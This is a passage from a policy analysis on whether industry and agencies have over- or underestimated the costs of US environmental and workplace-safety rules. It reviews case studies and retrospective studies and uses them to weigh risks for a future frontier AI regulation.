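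Yearly costs also appear to have been lower than forecast. The consultant had predicted that limits looser than OSHA's 1 ppm would cost $109 million a year, and had said that 1 ppm could not be reached at all. Goodstein and Hodges cite a later study in which Wharton School researchers estimated that meeting 1 ppm cost about $20 million a year. PVC prices rose by about 6 percent.

### Cotton dust

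Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, in textile workers. In 1976 OSHA proposed a limit of 200 micrograms per cubic meter for the whole industry. Its contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, estimated that dust-control equipment for textile mills would cost $1.1 billion. Two industry witnesses, Hovan Hocutt and Arthur Thomas, used a survey of 353 mills to estimate the cost at $543 million, about half the contractor's figure.

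The U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld most of the rule in 1981, explained much of the difference. The industry's witnesses had assumed looser limits for some stages of production, while the contractor had included machines that handled only synthetic fiber and gave off no cotton dust. Both witnesses worked for makers of dust-control equipment, which stood to sell more of it under the rule, so they didn't share the mills' motive for a high estimate.

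OSHA's final rule raised the limit to 750 micrograms for weaving and 500 for some other processes. The $543 million estimate was for even looser limits, but OSHA adopted it because the agency thought the witnesses had overstated costs in other ways. For instance, they had not accounted for mills that were replacing old machines anyway. Monitoring, waste processing and seed processing brought the total to $656.5 million.

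The Office of Technology Assessment found that the textile makers had spent $82.8 million a year on compliance, compared with OSHA's forecast of $280.3 million a year, both in 1982 dollars. The industry's $543 million figure was a one-time total, so it can't be compared directly with a yearly cost. But OSHA had based its forecast on the industry's figure, so that figure was probably too high as well.

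When the Court ruled in 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *High court bucks Reagan policy in cotton-dust ruling* reported the industry's public claim that the standard would cost $2.5 billion, more than four times what its own witnesses had told OSHA. The claim was close to the contractor's $2.7 billion estimate for the stricter 1976 proposal, including cotton ginning, which the final standard didn't cover. If the industry took its number from there, it was quoting a real estimate for a rule that OSHA never adopted. That would be misleading, but the claim came too late to change OSHA's analysis.

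### Sulfur dioxide and CFCs

Starting in 1995, the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required power companies to hold a tradable permit for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted. A firm won't normally pay more for a permit than it would cost to cut emissions by a ton, so the permit price is a rough measure of the cost of cutting emissions.

In 1997 a permit cost about $100, a fifteenth of the industry's forecast. That comparison overstates the industry's error, because the government had issued more permits than expected. Goodstein and Hodges put real compliance costs at an eighth to a quarter of the industry's forecast, or roughly $190 to $375 a ton. By that estimate, the EPA's forecast of $750 was also too high, by a factor of two to four. These results cover only about the first two years of the program.

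In a 1990 report for the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies, the economist Robert Hahn and a co-author predicted that the same amendments would eliminate at least 20,000 jobs, mostly through the closure of coke ovens at steel plants. Over almost seven years, fewer than 7,000 workers received the retraining aid that Congress had provided for people displaced by the amendments, and none came from a closed coke plant. Some people who lost jobs probably didn't claim the aid, but it is unlikely that a whole industry could have closed without any of its workers claiming it.

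The evidence on CFCs, the refrigerants and solvents that damage the ozone layer, is weaker, because it mostly compares one estimate with another. In 1988 the EPA expected that halving CFC production within ten years would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the goal was to end production by 1996, yet the estimate had fallen to $2.45. For cars, even the later figure is an estimate with a tenfold range, and the carmakers had overestimated by a factor of between about 1.6 and 30. Industry also found some substitutes within two years that forecasters had not expected for eight or nine.

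### Forecasts that were right or too low

The strongest example in industry's favor is OSHA's 1978 lead rule, which cut the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic meter to 50. Secondary smelters, which recover lead from scrap such as old batteries, faced the hardest task. OSHA expected new smelting technology to help them, but the only US smelter that used it went bankrupt. In early 1994, lead levels in the plants' air were still well above the new limit, and in most plants they were above the old one. The smelters relied on respirators and hygiene instead.

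The smelters had invested at most $20 million, against OSHA's estimate of $150 million (both in 1992 dollars), because they hadn't done most of the work. The more than sevenfold gap therefore doesn't show that OSHA overestimated the cost. The industry's doubts about feasibility look at least partly justified, though lax enforcement and a collapse in the price of lead also slowed progress.

Hospitals spent modestly more than the $23.7 million a year that OSHA forecast for its 1984 limit on ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas. The forecast included nothing for changes to existing ventilation. But about three-quarters of the hospitals also spent money the rule didn't require, cutting exposure far below the legal limit, partly from fear of lawsuits. A 1987 formaldehyde limit cost metal foundries $6 million a year, about half the $11.4 million OSHA had forecast. Most foundries had switched to cheaper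 low-formaldehyde resins. The few that installed ventilation paid considerably more than OSHA had assumed.

OSHA was also too optimistic about a 1988 rule that let factories use electronic sensors to trigger power presses. It forecast savings of about $182 million a year and costs of $49–77 million. Six years later, almost no factory had adopted the sensors, because the rule required an independent body to certify each installation and none would accept the legal liability. A frontier AI rule that relied on licensed outside verifiers, as the July FRONTIER text does, could stall for the same reason.

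Goodstein and Hodges report that cleanup has usually cost more than forecast. In 1972 the EPA estimated that secondary sewage treatment would require $12.6 billion, and spending on sewage treatment passed $160 billion by 1981, though the two figures may not cover the same work. Cost overruns for toxic waste cleanup under the federal Superfund program averaged 44 percent. These overruns are more like those of large public works than like errors in a firm's forecast of its own compliance cost.

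None of these counterexamples is a dollar forecast by regulated firms that proved too low. This is some evidence that industry's errors are overestimates, but the evidence is limited because few industry forecasts have been checked.

### From a wrong forecast to a manipulated one

Consultants working for the government made many of the same mistakes as industry. OSHA's consultant on vinyl chloride was wrong by a factor of four, and its contractor on cotton dust gave a higher estimate than the industry's own witnesses. Goodstein and Hodges blame forecasters' habit of assuming that firms will add controls to their existing equipment and change nothing else. Hahn's report openly left out technical improvements because they were hard to predict. The forecast was bad, but readers could see what was missing, so the omission doesn't fit the definition of manipulation.

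An agency may even prefer a high estimate. OSHA had to show that its limits were feasible, and it could best defend that finding in court by pricing well-documented equipment. It based its cost figures on conventional controls even though it knew that the low-formaldehyde resins were already on sale and that the textile mills were modernizing.

A wrong forecast is excusable if it missed a new technology that nobody could have foreseen. New technology explains much of the forecast error in the CFC case and some of it in the vinyl chloride case, where a company commercialized a new "stripping" process within a year of the rule. The excuse is weaker if firms were already developing the technology. Firms treat such work as a trade secret and have little reason to mention it to a regulator, so an agency can't easily tell whether they failed to foresee a technology or didn't disclose it.

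A forecast can also look inflated because the agency later relaxed the rule. Goodstein and Hodges cite a consultant's estimate of $700 million a year for the 1976 cotton dust proposal, more than eight times the eventual cost. OSHA's estimate for the relaxed final rule was only 3.4 times too high. The mills were also modernizing to compete with foreign producers, so the size of each overestimate depends on how much of their new machinery counts as a cost of the rule.

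Incomplete compliance explains the low spending on lead, but it probably doesn't explain the vinyl chloride result. A survey from about 1975 for NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace health research, found some workers exposed to more than 1 ppm at two of three vinyl chloride plants, but the companies were still within the 18 months they took to comply.

For sulfur dioxide, unrelated price changes caused much of the gap between forecast and actual costs. Railroad deregulation made it cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal, and competition from that coal helped halve the price of scrubbers, the devices that remove sulfur from smoke, between 1990 and 1995. A utility's honest estimate based on 1990 scrubber prices would have been far too high by 1997.

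The Office of Technology Assessment's choice of cases also makes its study weaker evidence of how often industry exaggerates. It picked vinyl chloride and cotton dust partly because good studies already existed, and both were famous. It chose three other rules for their controversy and prominence, and argued that looking at the hardest rules strengthened its finding that OSHA's rules were workable. But controversial rules are also where industry's warnings are likely to be loudest. The office chose only two of the eight rules more or less at random, the power-press rule and one on platforms for window cleaning and similar work. In both, the main error was OSHA's own optimism about savings.

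The studies are not fully independent of one another either. Ruth Ruttenberg, who studied grain elevators for the office, later wrote *Counting the Cost of Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (2002) with Thomas McGarity, a member of the office's advisory panel. Her firm, Ruth Ruttenberg and Associates, also prepared *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) for the campaign group Public Citizen. The comparisons also cover only rules that governments adopted. If a high forecast persuades an agency to drop a rule, there is no compliance cost to compare with the forecast.

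These objections apply least to the vinyl chloride case. The companies met a limit about as strict as the one OSHA had proposed, mostly with methods OSHA had identified beforehand, such as sealing leaks and improving ventilation. Falling input prices did not lower their costs. The figure for what they spent comes from the companies themselves, which had no obvious reason to understate it. But this is a single famous case, and the industry's clearest error was about what was possible rather than about a dollar amount.

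It is harder to say whether the industry believed its own warnings. Within about four months it went from calling any limit below 50 ppm nearly impossible to offering to meet an average of 10 ppm, which looks like bargaining. But the two statements came from different trade associations, and engineers may have learned something in between. OSHA's consultant also thought 1 ppm was unachievable, and no plant had yet shown how to achieve it. OSHA rejected the warnings without having to decide whether they were sincere.

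## How industry figures reach agencies and what agencies do with them

An outside figure can enter an official analysis almost unchanged, as when OSHA adopted the industry witnesses' estimate for cotton dust. It is hard to know how often this happens, because figures reach agencies in several ways, some of which leave few records.

| Route | Who can see the figure | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
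| Contacts before the proposal | Agency staff, and outsiders if the agency logs the contact | Commenters, if the proposal reveals the figure |
| Site visits and contractor interviews | The agency and its contractor. Outsiders often see only averages. | Commenters can dispute the averages but not each firm's answers. |
| Commissioned studies | Anyone, once the study is in the docket (the public file on the rule). The raw data may stay private. | Commenters, and witnesses if there is a hearing |
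| Written comments | Anyone, apart from material the agency keeps confidential | Anyone who files before the comment period closes |
| Meetings at OIRA | OIRA logs the meeting and releases any documents, but not a transcript. | Anyone who asks OIRA for a meeting of their own |
| Lawsuits | The judges and the parties | The parties, mostly with evidence already in the agency's record |

### Before the proposal

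*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines a set of 90 rules on toxic air pollutants that the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009. It counts the EPA's contacts with outside groups using the agency's logs, which recorded many of the early contacts. Before publishing a proposal, the EPA had an average of 178 contacts per rule, about 170 of them with industry. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule, and public interest groups averaged fewer than one. Roughly half of the industry contacts were informal meetings, calls and letters, and the rest were written exchanges involving formal requests for information.

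The formal requests probably brought in most of the cost data, but the study counted contacts and didn't record what figures they contained.

Agency staff often want this help. Wagner and colleagues quote one EPA official who said that staff working alone would write ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Companies also see the advantage of getting involved early. An official at one company described spending about nine months turning its internal practices into a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really started work. The official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact".

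The EPA had no legal duty to log these contacts, and its logs are incomplete. Even a complete log would not show how much the contacts changed the rules, because industry often gets involved before staff write a first draft, which leaves no earlier version to compare. Yackee (2011) points out that the vast majority of rulemaking studies leave out this stage.

An agency can also send its staff or a contractor to watch a firm at work. OMB's paperwork regulations require clearance for a questionnaire to ten or more firms, but not for direct observation or the unscripted conversation that goes with it. For a frontier AI rule, a visitor could time a developer's staff as they run a safety test. That would be better evidence than a forecast from the developer's lawyers, although the developer would still have a say in which test the visitor saw.

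Whoever commissions a study chooses its question. The plastics industry's trade association, for example, asked Arthur D. Little about a complete halt in vinyl chloride supplies. Agencies' contractors make mistakes too, but an agency can compare the industry's estimates with its contractor's when both are in the record, as they were for cotton dust.

### Written comments

Rivals and critics can challenge a firm's figure in a public comment only if the firm submits it early enough in the comment period. If the firm files on the last day, they have no formal chance to respond unless the agency reopens the docket.

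*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had important influence over the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business had more influence on rules where it sent a larger share of the comments.

Industry sent 81 percent of the comments on the EPA's air-toxics rules. To measure the comments' effect, Wagner and colleagues had law students read the EPA's own account of the significant comments on each rule and sort its responses by whether they weakened or strengthened the rule. On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. Of those changes, 83 percent weakened the rule.

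The share of changes that weakened EPA rules was close to industry's share of the comments, so much of the imbalance could come from the number of industry comments alone. The EPA was also more receptive to requests for weaker rules, rejecting about a third of them but more than half of the requests for stronger ones. Since the EPA seldom named the commenters, the researchers assumed that industry had prompted the weakening changes. They couldn't reliably separate large changes from small ones, and their coders often disagreed, especially about the rare changes that strengthened a rule. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting to weaken them later.

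Both studies mostly cover rules that few people outside the industry noticed. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006) looked at 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Congress has several frontier AI bills before it, so it would probably watch a frontier AI rule closely. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, reports that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when the comment was about substance.

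### Comments from groups that firms fund

An agency that doubts a company's figure may look for support from someone with different interests, and firms have a reason to supply it. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center in an interview that her research found agencies are especially likely to change rules in response to comments from coalitions of diverse organizations.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched federal comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of corporate foundations. Their sample included 892 large companies that had commented at least once and 11,002 non-profits that had commented and received a grant from one of the foundations. In the year after a donation, a non-profit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. The estimate accounts for some pairs of firms and non-profits always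 being interested in the same subjects.

The researchers also found that non-profits' comments were closer in wording to a firm's comments when the firm had recently given them money. When a recent grantee of the firm had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer in wording to the firm's comments and more likely to cite the firm by name.

Bertrand and colleagues consider two explanations. Non-profits may change what they say in return for money, or firms may fund groups that already agree with them, which helps those groups comment. Even under the second explanation, an agency that doesn't know about the grant will think the firm has more independent support than it does. On rules that OIRA classes as significant, agencies received three comments from non-profits with a financial tie to a commenting firm for every five comments from the firms themselves. These counts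 omit ties based only on direct gifts from companies or their executives, which the researchers couldn't trace.

With cost figures, an agency risks mistaking one source for two. If a developer estimates 20,000 staff hours and a research group it funds repeats the number, the second comment adds no evidence. The study compared language in general, so it doesn't establish that grantees repeat their donors' figures. An agency could reduce the risk by asking commenters who funds them and where each number came from.

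### Meetings at OIRA

Outsiders can ask to meet OIRA officials while they review a rule, and the officials generally agree. In the 1980s, critics complained that business groups were privately influencing rules through OIRA. To address this, Executive Order 12866 required OIRA in 1993 to log these meetings and make written submissions public. But a lobbyist can still give OIRA a figure orally, without putting it in writing. OIRA also reviews a final rule after the agency has dealt with the public comments, so people who disagree with a new figure may not hear of it before the rule is final.

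Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Interest groups lobbied OIRA on 126 of them during its review. For those 126 rules, the researchers used text-comparison software to measure how much the wording changed between the draft the agency sent to OIRA and the rule it published. The median change was 11 percent. Their statistical model allowed for the possibility that groups choose to lobby on unusual rules.

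Each additional group that lobbied was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more change in a rule, and each additional meeting attended only by industry with 2.3 points more. The estimate for meetings attended only by public interest groups was larger, at about 5 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study is therefore good evidence that rules change more when industry lobbies alone, but weak evidence that public interest groups have less effect per meeting.

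Haeder and Yackee describe one Food and Drug Administration rule where the drug industry requested, in a document, a delay in the effective date for an asthma drug, and the final rule delayed it by a year. They treat this as suggestive and say their overall results show an association that may or may not be causal. They did not measure whether the changes made rules stricter or looser. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* calls the results further evidence that OIRA is a fundamentally deregulatory institution, which goes further than the study does.

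There is fairly strong evidence that industry influences rules, but much weaker evidence that it does so through distorted figures. The research on comments, donations and OIRA meetings measures changes in rules or similarities in wording. None of it tracks whether an agency changed a cost estimate, and about half of the lobbied rules in the OIRA study didn't need a formal cost-benefit analysis. A firm can persuade an agency to drop a requirement without citing a cost figure, by making a legal argument, raising a technical objection or threatening political trouble. A direct test would compare the cost estimate in each proposal with the figures that commenters sent and with the estimate in the final analysis.

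### How lawsuits raise the stakes

In 2011 a disputed cost helped block a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates US financial markets. The rule would have required companies to include some shareholders' board candidates in their voting materials. Two business associations, the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce, sued, arguing that boards would spend heavily to defeat such candidates. The SEC had acknowledged that possibility but suggested that boards might choose not to oppose them, and it did not estimate the expense.

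In *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, a federal appeals court struck the rule down as arbitrary and capricious. The court said the SEC could have used evidence on spending in earlier contested elections, and should have either estimated the cost or explained why it couldn't. It also faulted how the SEC assessed the benefits and responded to commenters.

The ruling makes it risky for an agency to leave a serious cost unestimated, though it doesn't oblige the agency to accept an industry's number. An agency with no data of its own may find that number the easiest to defend. Courts mostly consider only the record the agency had when it made its decision, so firms have good reason to submit their figures early. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, a commentary in The Regulatory Review, argues that agencies have to answer detailed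 comments to satisfy judges, and that regulated firms write most of those comments.

The threat of a lawsuit may matter more than the lawsuits themselves. Wagner reports in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8 percent of the 90 air-toxics rules. Yet the earlier study of the same rules found that the EPA revised about 70 percent of them at least once after finalizing them, and most of these revisions didn't go through public comment. Some of the revisions probably came out of negotiations with firms that had sued or threatened to.

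The statute partly determines how closely a court examines an agency's numbers. The SEC's statute required it to consider effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation. Bull and Ellig read 33 appellate opinions for *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2018) and found that courts applied much closer scrutiny when a statute listed the specific costs and benefits an agency must consider. When a statute required the agency only to "consider" costs, some courts were just as strict and others deferred almost completely.

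Supporters of regulation can also use the courts. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) cites an earlier review of major cases, which found that courts rejected 57 percent of the challenges to an agency's economic analysis. Of the decisions against the agency, 56 percent suggested that it had regulated too little.

Carrigan and colleagues also tested whether rules with better analyses fare better in court. They studied 126 major rules proposed between 2008 and 2013, using scores from 0 to 20 that trained evaluators had given each analysis. Courts had struck down 23 of the rules at least in part. When the agency had explained how it used the analysis, each extra point was associated with a 3.7 percentage-point lower chance that a court would strike down part of the rule. Without that explanation, they found no detectable link between the score and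 the outcome in court.

The exact size of that effect is uncertain because the study covers only 23 defeats and uses more than 20 control variables. The scores measure how thorough an analysis is, such as whether it considers alternatives and accounts for costs, but not whether its cost estimates turned out to be right. An analysis built carefully on inflated figures from developers could score well and hold up in court.

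### When the analysis changes little

Industry figures matter less if agencies don't use their analyses to make decisions. Carrigan and colleagues cite several assessments that conclude the analyses have little influence, and others that argue agencies write them mainly to defend a rule in court. In their own sample, agencies explained how the analysis had affected the rule in only 53 of 126 cases. When Congress relaxed the Consumer Product Safety Commission's duty to compare costs and benefits, the commission stopped doing the analysis because it expected to issue rules faster without it.

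If an agency decides on a rule before estimating its cost, a figure distorted in either direction will change the estimate but not what the rule requires. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that distorted figures do much damage. But researchers have found individual cases in which analysis probably improved a major rule. And under the regulatory budget that Executive Order 14192 set up, the cost estimate counts against an agency's cap even if little thought went into the analysis.

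Industry figures can also influence a rule early, even if the agency analyzes costs late. Industry's contacts with the EPA began before there was a proposal, when staff were still deciding what to require. Suppose a developer tells an official by phone that a monthly audit would cost $20 million, and the official drops the idea before anyone writes it down. The published analysis would then estimate the cost of only the cheaper rule, perhaps accurately, and commenters couldn't challenge the $20 million figure because they would never see it.

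## How accurate agency estimates have been across many rules

If firms inflate the figures they supply and agencies use them without correction, official cost estimates should be too high on average. Researchers can test this only on rules where somebody later worked out what compliance cost, and such studies are scarce. Agencies tend to move their staff to the next rule, and reviewing an old estimate can embarrass whoever made it.

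### The samples

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares forecasts with later costs for 28 rules, mostly from the EPA and OSHA. The agency's forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. EPA and OSHA forecasts of unit cost, meaning the cost per ton of pollution removed or per vehicle repaired, were too low about as often as too high.

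An earlier version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), gives results for each of 25 rules. To find them, the researchers searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both an agency forecast and a fairly detailed later study. They called a forecast accurate if the later cost fell within the forecast's range or, if the forecast was a single figure, within 25 percent of it. The abstract mentions six underestimates, but the results table lists six for unit cost and two for total cost.

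OMB's review, *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), found a more even split between overestimates and underestimates. It covers 47 rules that five agencies began between 1976 and 1995, which OMB chose because data on them existed. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reports that 40 of these rules had comparable figures, and that the cost forecast was too high for 16, too low for 12 and approximately accurate for 12. Nine of OMB's cases came from Harrington and his co-authors, so the two samples overlap.

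Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, add that only 5 of the 18 EPA rules in OMB's sample were economically significant, and that OMB took 13 of the 18 from a single unpublished study.

In 2014 the EPA published a study of five of its rules from 1995 to 2005. Judging by the case studies that Fraas and her co-authors summarize, the agency probably overestimated at least part of the cost of three of them, two on pulp and paper mills and one on a soil fumigant. It probably underestimated the cost of a rule on locomotives, at least for some types of locomotive. The evidence on the fifth rule, on arsenic in drinking water, did not indicate an overestimate or an underestimate. Most of the locomotive data came from a single industry expert, so a retrospective study can depend on industry as much as the original forecast did.

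Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules, including those five. They could compare actual total cost with the forecast for only three rules, and they reached no general conclusion about the direction of error. Two of the three authors work at the EPA, but they still report that the agency wrongly predicted how firms would comply with 10 of the 13 rules.

| Sample | Forecast too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
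|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 25 rules, total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 25 rules, unit cost | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| OMB, 47 rules | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 13 rules, total cost | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 13 rules, unit cost | 4 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Overestimates outnumber underestimates in every row. Simpson found the same pattern in ten earlier surveys, including one of eight British rules, where five forecasts were too high and two too low.

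### Total cost and unit cost

A rule can cost less in total than the agency forecast because the work was cheaper than expected, or because firms did less of it. The table below adapts an example from Harrington and colleagues. An agency expects each of 100 plants to cut its emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per plant.

| What happens | Total cost | Units removed per day | Cost per unit removed |
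|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast comes true | $20 million | 7,500 | $2,667 |
| 40 plants ignore the rule | $12 million | 4,500 | $2,667 |
| Plants find a method at half the price | $10 million | 7,500 | $1,333 |
| Plants were emitting only 50 units to begin with | $20 million | 2,500 | $8,000 |

If 40 plants ignore the rule, the agency's forecast of total cost is two-thirds too high, even though its estimates of cost per plant and cost per unit were correct. The public also gets only 60 percent of the expected benefit. If firms had exaggerated the cost of the work, the agency's estimates of both total cost and unit cost would be too high, as in the third row.

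OSHA's 1976 limit on coke oven emissions resembles the second row. Companies spent far less than OSHA had forecast, mainly because many of them didn't fully comply. An exemption can also shrink the total. When the EPA banned the pesticide dinoseb in 1986, it expected peanut farmers to lose about $70 million in the first year. It then gave farmers in several southern states an exemption to use paraquat, which was more cost-effective, and they ended up saving about $400,000 a year.

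Of the 12 rules whose total cost the agency overestimated, it also overestimated unit cost for seven. Its unit cost estimate was about right for two and too low for three. The sample also contains eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits or road tolls, which are rare in practice but which economists like to study. The agency overestimated unit cost for seven of those eight. Costs are hard to predict under such rules because firms can look for the cheapest method.

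Excluding those eight rules, estimates of unit cost were too high for five rules, about right for six and too low for six. The five overestimates were for OSHA's rules on vinyl chloride, cotton dust and formaldehyde and two California rules on cars and fuel. The frontier AI bills in Congress rely on audits, reports and licenses rather than tradable permits, so these 17 rules are probably the better comparison.

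The unit cost estimates for these 17 rules are evidence against the simplest version of the argument that industry distorts official estimates. If firms routinely inflated the price of a control device and agencies used that price, the estimates should have been too high more often than too low, and they weren't.

Firms could still raise the total cost estimate by leaving errors in the baseline uncorrected. Harrington and colleagues note that an agency with out-of-date records of the equipment firms have already installed will overestimate how much work remains. A firm that notices the error has a reason to keep quiet, but the error also makes the rule's benefits look larger, so keeping quiet might not help the firm much.

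### Whether unbiased forecasts could produce the same record

Simpson, then at the EPA, argues that agencies could overestimate most of the time without being biased. A forecast is unbiased if it equals the average of all possible costs. Suppose the number of plants and the cost per plant are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Their product, the total cost, averages 0.25. But a few very expensive outcomes pull that average up, and half of all outcomes are below 0.19. An agency that always forecast 0.25 would be right on average but too high about 60 percent of the time.

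Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the unbiased forecast is $100 million. That forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, so the average ratio is 1.33 even though the forecast is unbiased.

In Simpson's plant example, if forecasts within 25 percent of the actual cost count as accurate, 50 percent would be too high and 32 percent too low, a ratio of about three to two. OMB's ratio of 16 to 12 is no more lopsided. The ratio of 14 to 3 among the 28 rules is harder to explain. If the rules were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 20, though a distribution with more extreme outcomes would make it more likely. Simpson's explanation also requires an occasional rule that costs far more than its forecast. The two underestimated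 totals in the 25-rule version were both for small rules, a pesticide ban and a rule on work platforms.

Simpson then tested for bias more directly, using 18 rules with usable cost totals from both before and after the rule took effect. He fitted a straight line predicting the later cost from the forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. He got an intercept of −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and a slope of 0.948 (standard error 0.084), so he couldn't reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. But a slope anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.13 would fit his data, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. Eight of the 18 rules were Dutch, and only one came from the EPA.

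Individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost. Simpson suggests that the main problem with official estimates may be inaccuracy rather than bias.

### Errors in paperwork estimates

Estimates of burden hours also have problems unrelated to who supplied the figures. *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 information collections, the 50 largest at each of four agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies to convert the hours into dollars. For 76 of the collections, the agency had not done so, but OMB had approved them anyway. Fifty of the 76 came from the Internal Revenue Service.

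The errors went in both directions. The Agriculture Department put one recordkeeping cost for country-of-origin food labels at $192.9 million in the text of its submission and $358.7 million in a summary table. The department's own assumptions implied $463.2 million, $270 million more than the lower figure. The Department of Health and Human Services overestimated the time required for a health insurance information collection by about 12.8 million hours, which officials blamed on two arithmetic mistakes. The Transportation Department left a 30-second task out of its estimate for a vehicle inspection form, making the total about 450,000 hours too low.

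GAO found these slips and inconsistencies by redoing the arithmetic. They show that an estimate can pass review at both the agency and OMB without anyone catching a large mistake. They can't show whether agencies are biased, because redoing the arithmetic doesn't measure how long people took to fill in the forms.

Of 161 collections that agencies opened to comment through a separate notice, only 10 drew comments about the burden estimate. Agencies changed the estimate in only two of those cases, raising it both times. In one, a trade association said that developing an organic food label and getting it approved took 10 to 60 hours. The Agriculture Department had assumed one hour and raised its figure to 10. It didn't use the top of the range because the association hadn't done a formal survey. The association may well have been right, but the department relied on the word of an interested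 party. Transportation Department officials said they assume an estimate is accurate if nobody comments on it.

### The charge that agencies inflate benefits and omit costs

Critics of regulation argue that agencies make their own rules look better than they are. The Mercatus Center's *Inflated Benefits in Agencies' Economic Analysis* notes that in OMB's 2011 report, only 13 of 54 major rules had a breakdown of both benefits and costs. It also objects to counting savings on electricity bills from energy-efficiency rules as a benefit to buyers who had preferred cheaper appliances, perhaps for good reasons.

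The Mercatus Center's main example is fine soot. Cutting it accounts for most of the benefits of the EPA's air pollution rules. Since 2009 the EPA has counted deaths avoided by cutting soot even below the lowest level at which studies had measured harm. The center argues that the EPA offered little scientific support for the change and had previously assumed that the risk tapered off.

Fraas and Morgenstern (2014) report in *Identifying the analytical implications of alternative regulatory philosophies* that the EPA had also assumed no safe level of soot from 2002 to 2006, under President George W. Bush, before adopting a cut-off of 10 micrograms per cubic meter. They calculate that the EPA's changes in method together roughly doubled the estimated benefits of some soot rules. But they find no evidence that this significantly raised the share of rules whose benefits exceeded their costs,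 because most of the affected rules already passed that test easily.

A wider set of comparisons gives the charge some support. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites reviews by the research group Resources for the Future that covered the benefits of 22 rules or requirements. Agencies overestimated the benefits by at least 25 percent in 10 cases, were relatively accurate in 6 and underestimated them in 6.

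In *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Shapiro and Morrall, who had both worked at OIRA, studied 109 rules. The rules whose estimated benefits exceeded costs by less than $100 million had thinner analyses than the others. They suggest that agencies may have felt pressure to show a positive result and cut corners to get one. The pattern fits that explanation, but they didn't observe the pressure directly.

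Some agency estimates have also omitted costs. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of five EPA rules on hazardous waste. In three of them, the agency left out wastes such as batteries and fluorescent lamps because it wasn't sure the rules would cover them. It later decided that they did, and then exempted those wastes, saving an estimated $200 million.

Agencies seldom count managers' diverted attention, discouraged investment or slower innovation. Economists who model the whole economy have estimated that the long-run cost of regulation is 30 to 50 percent higher than what firms spend directly. The retrospective samples mostly leave out the same costs as the agencies, so a forecast can look too high in them even if it omitted much of the rule's cost to society.

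Agencies can overestimate costs and benefits at the same time, often through a single mistake. When firms do less than a rule requires, both spending and benefits fall short of the estimates. In the 25-rule sample, agencies overestimated the cut in pollution for nine rules and underestimated it for four. The EPA's 1992 vehicle inspection program better fits the critics' charge that agencies shade their estimates to justify rules. Repairs cost slightly more than the EPA had forecast and cut emissions far less. But if the EPA and OSHA did this routinely, one would expect their cost estimates to be systematically too low, and Harrington and colleagues found no such pattern.

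### Why the direction of an error doesn't reveal its cause

Agencies have overestimated total costs more often than they have underestimated them. Inflated industry figures could contribute to that, since Harrington and colleagues say most of the data behind cost estimates comes directly or indirectly from industry. But they also describe several causes that involve no deception. The EPA office that wrote water pollution standards deliberately estimated an upper bound. Firms often quote the price of off-the-shelf equipment because they won't pay engineers to find something better for a rule that may never take effect. And agencies sometimes soften a rule days before issuing it without updating the estimate.

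Another of their explanations, which is harder to call innocent, is that firms will complain about an estimate that is far too low, but nobody has much reason to complain about one that is too high. Over time, agencies correct the low errors and keep the high ones, even if their first drafts are unbiased. The published total is the same whether firms knew it was too high and kept silent or never checked it.

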